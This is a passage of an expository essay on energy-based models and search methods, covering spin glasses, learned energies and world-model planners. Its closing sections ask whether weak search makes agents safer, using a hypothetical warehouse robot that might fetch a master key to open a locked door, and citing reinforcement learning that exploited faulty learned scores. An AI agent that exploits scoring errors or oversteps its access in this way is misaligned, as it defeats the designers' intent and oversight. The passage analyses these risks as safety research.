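A system with a hundred two-valued units has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ configurations, so checking them all would be quicker than cooling to T = 0.1. Engineers cool much faster than this and give up the guarantee.

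We can also smooth the landscape by replacing each value of E with its average over a bell-shaped region of width 0.6. The two valleys then merge into one, with its floor at about y = −0.36. Descent on the smoothed energy reaches that point from any start, and descent on the original energy then continues to −1.04. Dai and Du describe a method called IRED that learns a series of landscapes, from the smoothest to the sharpest, and descends each in turn. It solved harder Sudoku puzzles than those in its training data. Smoothing can mislead, though, because it may erase a deep but narrow valley.

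Population search follows many candidates at once. *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization* (2025) uses it for problems with many constraints, such as colouring a map so that neighbouring regions differ. A network learns an energy for one constraint, and the energy of a larger problem is the sum of the energies of its constraints. The search copies candidates with low energies, drops those with high ones, adds noise and moves each remaining candidate a little downhill. Dai and Du report that the search solved more problems when it used more candidates.

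Descent on a sum of energies may need a population of candidate solutions, because adding energies can create extra minima where a single candidate gets stuck. Take (y − 2)² and (y + 2)², and cap each at 1. Each capped energy has a single lowest point, but their sum has two, at 2 and −2. Without the caps, the sum has only one, at 0, because both terms are convex (bowl-shaped), and a sum of convex functions is convex. *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore uses energies that stay convex when added. That makes descent reliable, but it can't make a hard problem easy. In graph colouring, for example, the lowest point may be a compromise such as "half red, half blue", which still has to be turned into a valid colouring.

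### Spin glasses and the limits of every maximiser

Physicists have a standard example of a landscape full of traps. A spin glass is a material whose atoms act as tiny magnets, where some pairs have a lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point in opposite ways. Often no arrangement suits every pair. With three two-valued units and the energy

E = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃

every pair would have to differ to reach −3. But with only two values to go round, at least two of the units agree, so the lowest possible energy is −1.

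In 1982 Francisco Barahona proved that finding the lowest-energy state of a three-dimensional spin glass is NP-hard. A method that always found this state in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the number of units, could also be used to solve a large class of other problems in polynomial time, including the map-colouring problem. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

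Suppose a utility maximiser has to put 1,000 crates of chemicals into two rooms, where some pairs should be together and others apart. Its utility is the number of pairs it places correctly. This is a spin-glass problem with the sign reversed, and there are about 10³⁰¹ arrangements. A real maximiser would also have to restart its search, add noise or anneal, and would usually settle for a good arrangement without knowing whether it was the best.

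NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. The lowest-energy states of some spin glasses are easy to find, including those on flat grids with no outside magnetic field, and a nearly best answer is often much easier to find than the best one. But the result is enough to show the flaw in the original argument, which compares a real energy minimiser with an imaginary utility maximiser. If we allow the maximiser unlimited computing power, we should allow the minimiser the same, and then it finds the global minimum too.

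### Energies trained for descent

Nobody has to accept the landscape they are given if a network is going to learn it. Iterative reasoning through energy minimisation (IREM), which Dai and Du also describe, trains an energy by running descent on it. For a question x with the correct answer y, the system starts from a guess ŷ₀ and takes K steps,

ŷ_{k+1} = ŷ_k − η · (slope of E(x, ŷ) at ŷ_k)

and training changes the network to reduce ‖ŷ_K − y‖², the squared distance between where descent ended and where it should have ended. No one tells the network what the energy of any answer should be. It learns a landscape in which rolling downhill leads to the right place.

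On algorithmic tasks, IREM solved harder problems than those in its training data when it ran for more steps. Dai and Du caution that training with a fixed number of steps doesn't guarantee this.

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language, video and images. To predict the next token of a text, the model starts from a random distribution over tokens and revises it by descent on a learned energy, which measures how well the prediction fits the preceding text. The model can also make several predictions from different random starts and keep the one with the lowest energy. During training, the researchers added noise to the descent and varied the size and number of steps.

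They then measured whether extra computation helped on strings of nested brackets, which differ a lot from the training text. The table gives the percentage improvement in perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the actual text a higher probability.

| Training method | More steps | More steps, several candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 7.19 | 18.7 |
| Without noise | 17.2 | 17.0 |
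| Without varied numbers of steps | 0.00 | 9.65 |
| Without varied step sizes | −1.47 | 0.19 |

More descent steps helped with two of the training methods, made no difference with a third, and did slight harm with a fourth. The model trained without noise gained more from a longer descent but nothing further from choosing among candidates, whereas the model trained with noise got most of its gain from that choice. Gladstone and colleagues explain that noise makes training explore more of the landscape but makes any single descent perform worse.

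In the language tests, extra computation improved results by up to 29%, whereas an ordinary transformer can't use more computation on a single token. But the largest models had only 800 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The models also did poorly on data with many different good answers, such as all the possible photographs of a dog. The researchers think this is probably because they are trained on the assumption that the energy landscape is convex, or bowl-shaped, which leaves room for only one answer.

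Chen and colleagues, whose puzzle solver also descends a learned energy, warn that "convergence alone does not imply correctness". A search can settle on a wrong answer, so they added a training term that encourages the system to settle when its answer is right and keep moving when it is wrong. This seems to work better on some puzzles than others. When Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) retrained the system three times for *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, it solved an average of 99.85% of very hard Sudoku puzzles but 89.8% of mazes, with large differences between the maze runs.

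Hoover and colleagues' own solver uses a much simpler energy, a sum of learned terms for pairs of cells. It starts four searches from random fillings of the Sudoku grid and changes one cell at a time. The changes are partly random, which they found important for escaping local minima. The solver stops when any grid's energy falls to a threshold they set from the energies of solved puzzles in the training data.

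That threshold, which most planners lack, indicates roughly what energy a solution has, so the solver can detect when a local minimum is not a solution and continue searching. A delivery robot that has found a route with an energy of −9 cannot determine from that number whether a route with an energy of −10 exists.

### Planning with learned world models

Robots that plan by minimising the distance to a goal give the clearest comparison of search methods, because researchers can change the search while keeping the world model and the energy fixed.

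A gradient planner follows the slope of the predicted cost. The one in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) starts with a plan that applies no control and repeatedly adjusts that single plan to lower that cost, without any noise. The cross-entropy method (CEM) repeatedly draws random plans near the best ones so far, as the planner for Assran and colleagues' robot arms did, so it needs no slope. A related method, MPPI (model predictive path integral control), also draws many plans but then takes their weighted average, weighting plan k in proportion to exp(−cost_k/τ), where τ is a temperature.

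Gradient planners are fast but have a poor record. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that a world model is trained to predict the next state in recorded data, but planning uses it to evaluate action sequences generated by an optimiser. Following the gradient can lead to states and actions unlike any in the recordings, where the model's predictions are wrong. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) chose CEM partly for this reason and partly because random search is better at avoiding local minima, although it gives this as a rationale and not as a finding of its own.

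*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) ran CEM, MPPI, a gradient planner and iCEM, an improved version of CEM, on the same frozen world model. Among the sampling methods, iCEM had the highest success rate on two tasks (87.5% and 70.5%) and CEM on the other two (82.5% and 70.3%). The gradient planner took roughly a fiftieth of iCEM's time. But a network trained to propose actions directly, without search, did better than all of them and was faster still. The researchers also tried 12 settings of CEM across a 500-fold range of computing budgets, and none was both faster and more successful than the network.

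By contrast, *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a gradient planner that outperforms its gradient-free equivalent. Its researchers believe this is the first such result for a learned world model. The planner gives the descent a better starting point by using a trained policy's proposals and reusing earlier plans, and it addresses errors in the score by including a term for the uncertainty of the model's predictions.

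Sampling planners can also fail. If the way to a box is blocked, going left and going right may both be good plans, but their average drives into the obstacle. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) instead grows a tree of possible movements, which keeps different routes separate. On a real robot, it solved 29 of 30 problems, while CEM and MPPI solved 23. The gap was widest, at 9 out of 10 against 5 out of 10, when the robot had to make a detour before pushing an object. With so few trials, two equally good planners would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. Still, we would expect local search to fail on detours, since small changes to a direct plan don't turn it into a roundabout one.

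Researchers are also combining the methods. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (2026) uses descent to improve a few of CEM's best candidates in each round, and *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) adds randomness to gradient planning. All these planners minimise the same sort of energy, though some search much more locally than others. A planner that maximised a reward could use any of their search methods.

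### Does weak search make an agent safer?

A local search can miss a harmful plan. Suppose the warehouse robot improves its plan by changing one part at a time, and fetching the master key adds 0.3 to the plan's energy.

| Plan | Average energy |
|---|---|
| Usual route | −2.2 |
| Fetch the key but take the usual route | −1.9 |
| Try the locked door without the key | −1.5 |
| Fetch the key and use the locked door | −2.5 |

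Starting from the usual route, either change alone makes things worse, so the robot leaves the key in the office. A planner that compared all four plans would take the key. Many worrying plans also involve several steps that bring no benefit or make things worse until the last one is complete, so limited search offers some protection against them.

But the protection depends on where the search begins. If the robot learned its first draft from workers who always carry the key, it starts from the second plan, and the best single change is to use the locked door. It would also find the plan that uses the locked door if it could change two parts at once, or if it started from enough random plans. A designer who has tested the robot from one starting point therefore knows little about what it will do from another, just as we can't use a search that starts at y = 0 to predict where one that starts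 at y = 0.1 will end.

Local search can also stay with a harmful plan that a better search would reject. If the right-hand valley of the double-well energy represents a route through a playground and the deeper left-hand valley a safe road, a thorough maximiser would take the road. A robot using local descent would keep driving through the playground if it started on that side of the ridge.

The more serious problem is that a search doesn't have to go far to find errors in a learned score. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy took a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. In a single step of local search, they changed every pixel very slightly, using the slope of the network's error to choose the direction. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network now classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

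Such a small step can have a large effect because it changes so many numbers at once. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 of them. Suppose a score adds them up with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. If we change each number by 0.007 in whichever direction raises the score, the total rises by

150,528 × 0.007 × 0.01 = 10.5

If we choose the directions at random, the total typically changes by only about 0.03. So a gradient planner, though it searches only locally, may exploit errors that a sampling planner would be unlikely to find. Ordinary reinforcement learning also adjusts a policy in small steps, and in Carey's experiments that was enough to exploit all three faulty scores.

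Gladstone and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. They found that their models became more robust to their own errors as training went on, and they attribute this to using one network both to generate predictions and to check them. If descent leads to a wrong prediction during training, the training corrects the energy landscape at that point. This requires a right answer to compare with, which is always available for the next word of an existing text but not for what a robot should do in a warehouse it has never seen.

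Developers also have good reason to strengthen a weak search, just as they have good reason to lower a sampler's temperature. Any safety that comes from weak search will therefore probably shrink as computing gets cheaper.

### Locality belongs to the optimiser

The energy alone determines which points are global minima, but whether a search gets stuck at a point also depends on which moves it can make. The black-above-white picture is a local minimum for a network that changes one pixel at a time. If the network could also change half of the picture at once, it would turn the bottom half black, and the energy would fall from −104 to −232.

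The size of the steps can make the same difference. Gradient descent on the double-well energy from y = 2 ends in the right valley if η = 0.01. If η = 0.1, the first step crosses the ridge, going from 2 to −0.43, and the descent ends at the global minimum.

If a robot climbs the slope of the utility −E instead of descending the slope of the energy E, it visits the same points in the same order and stops in the same place. Developers use this kind of slope climbing to train most agents that people call reward maximisers.

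The shape of an energy determines how much a local search misses. On the double-well energy, it may miss the deeper well, and on a spin glass it will nearly always miss the lowest-energy state. On a convex energy with a lowest point, descent with suitable steps approaches that point from any start, so an agent that used only local descent would be a perfect maximiser of −E.
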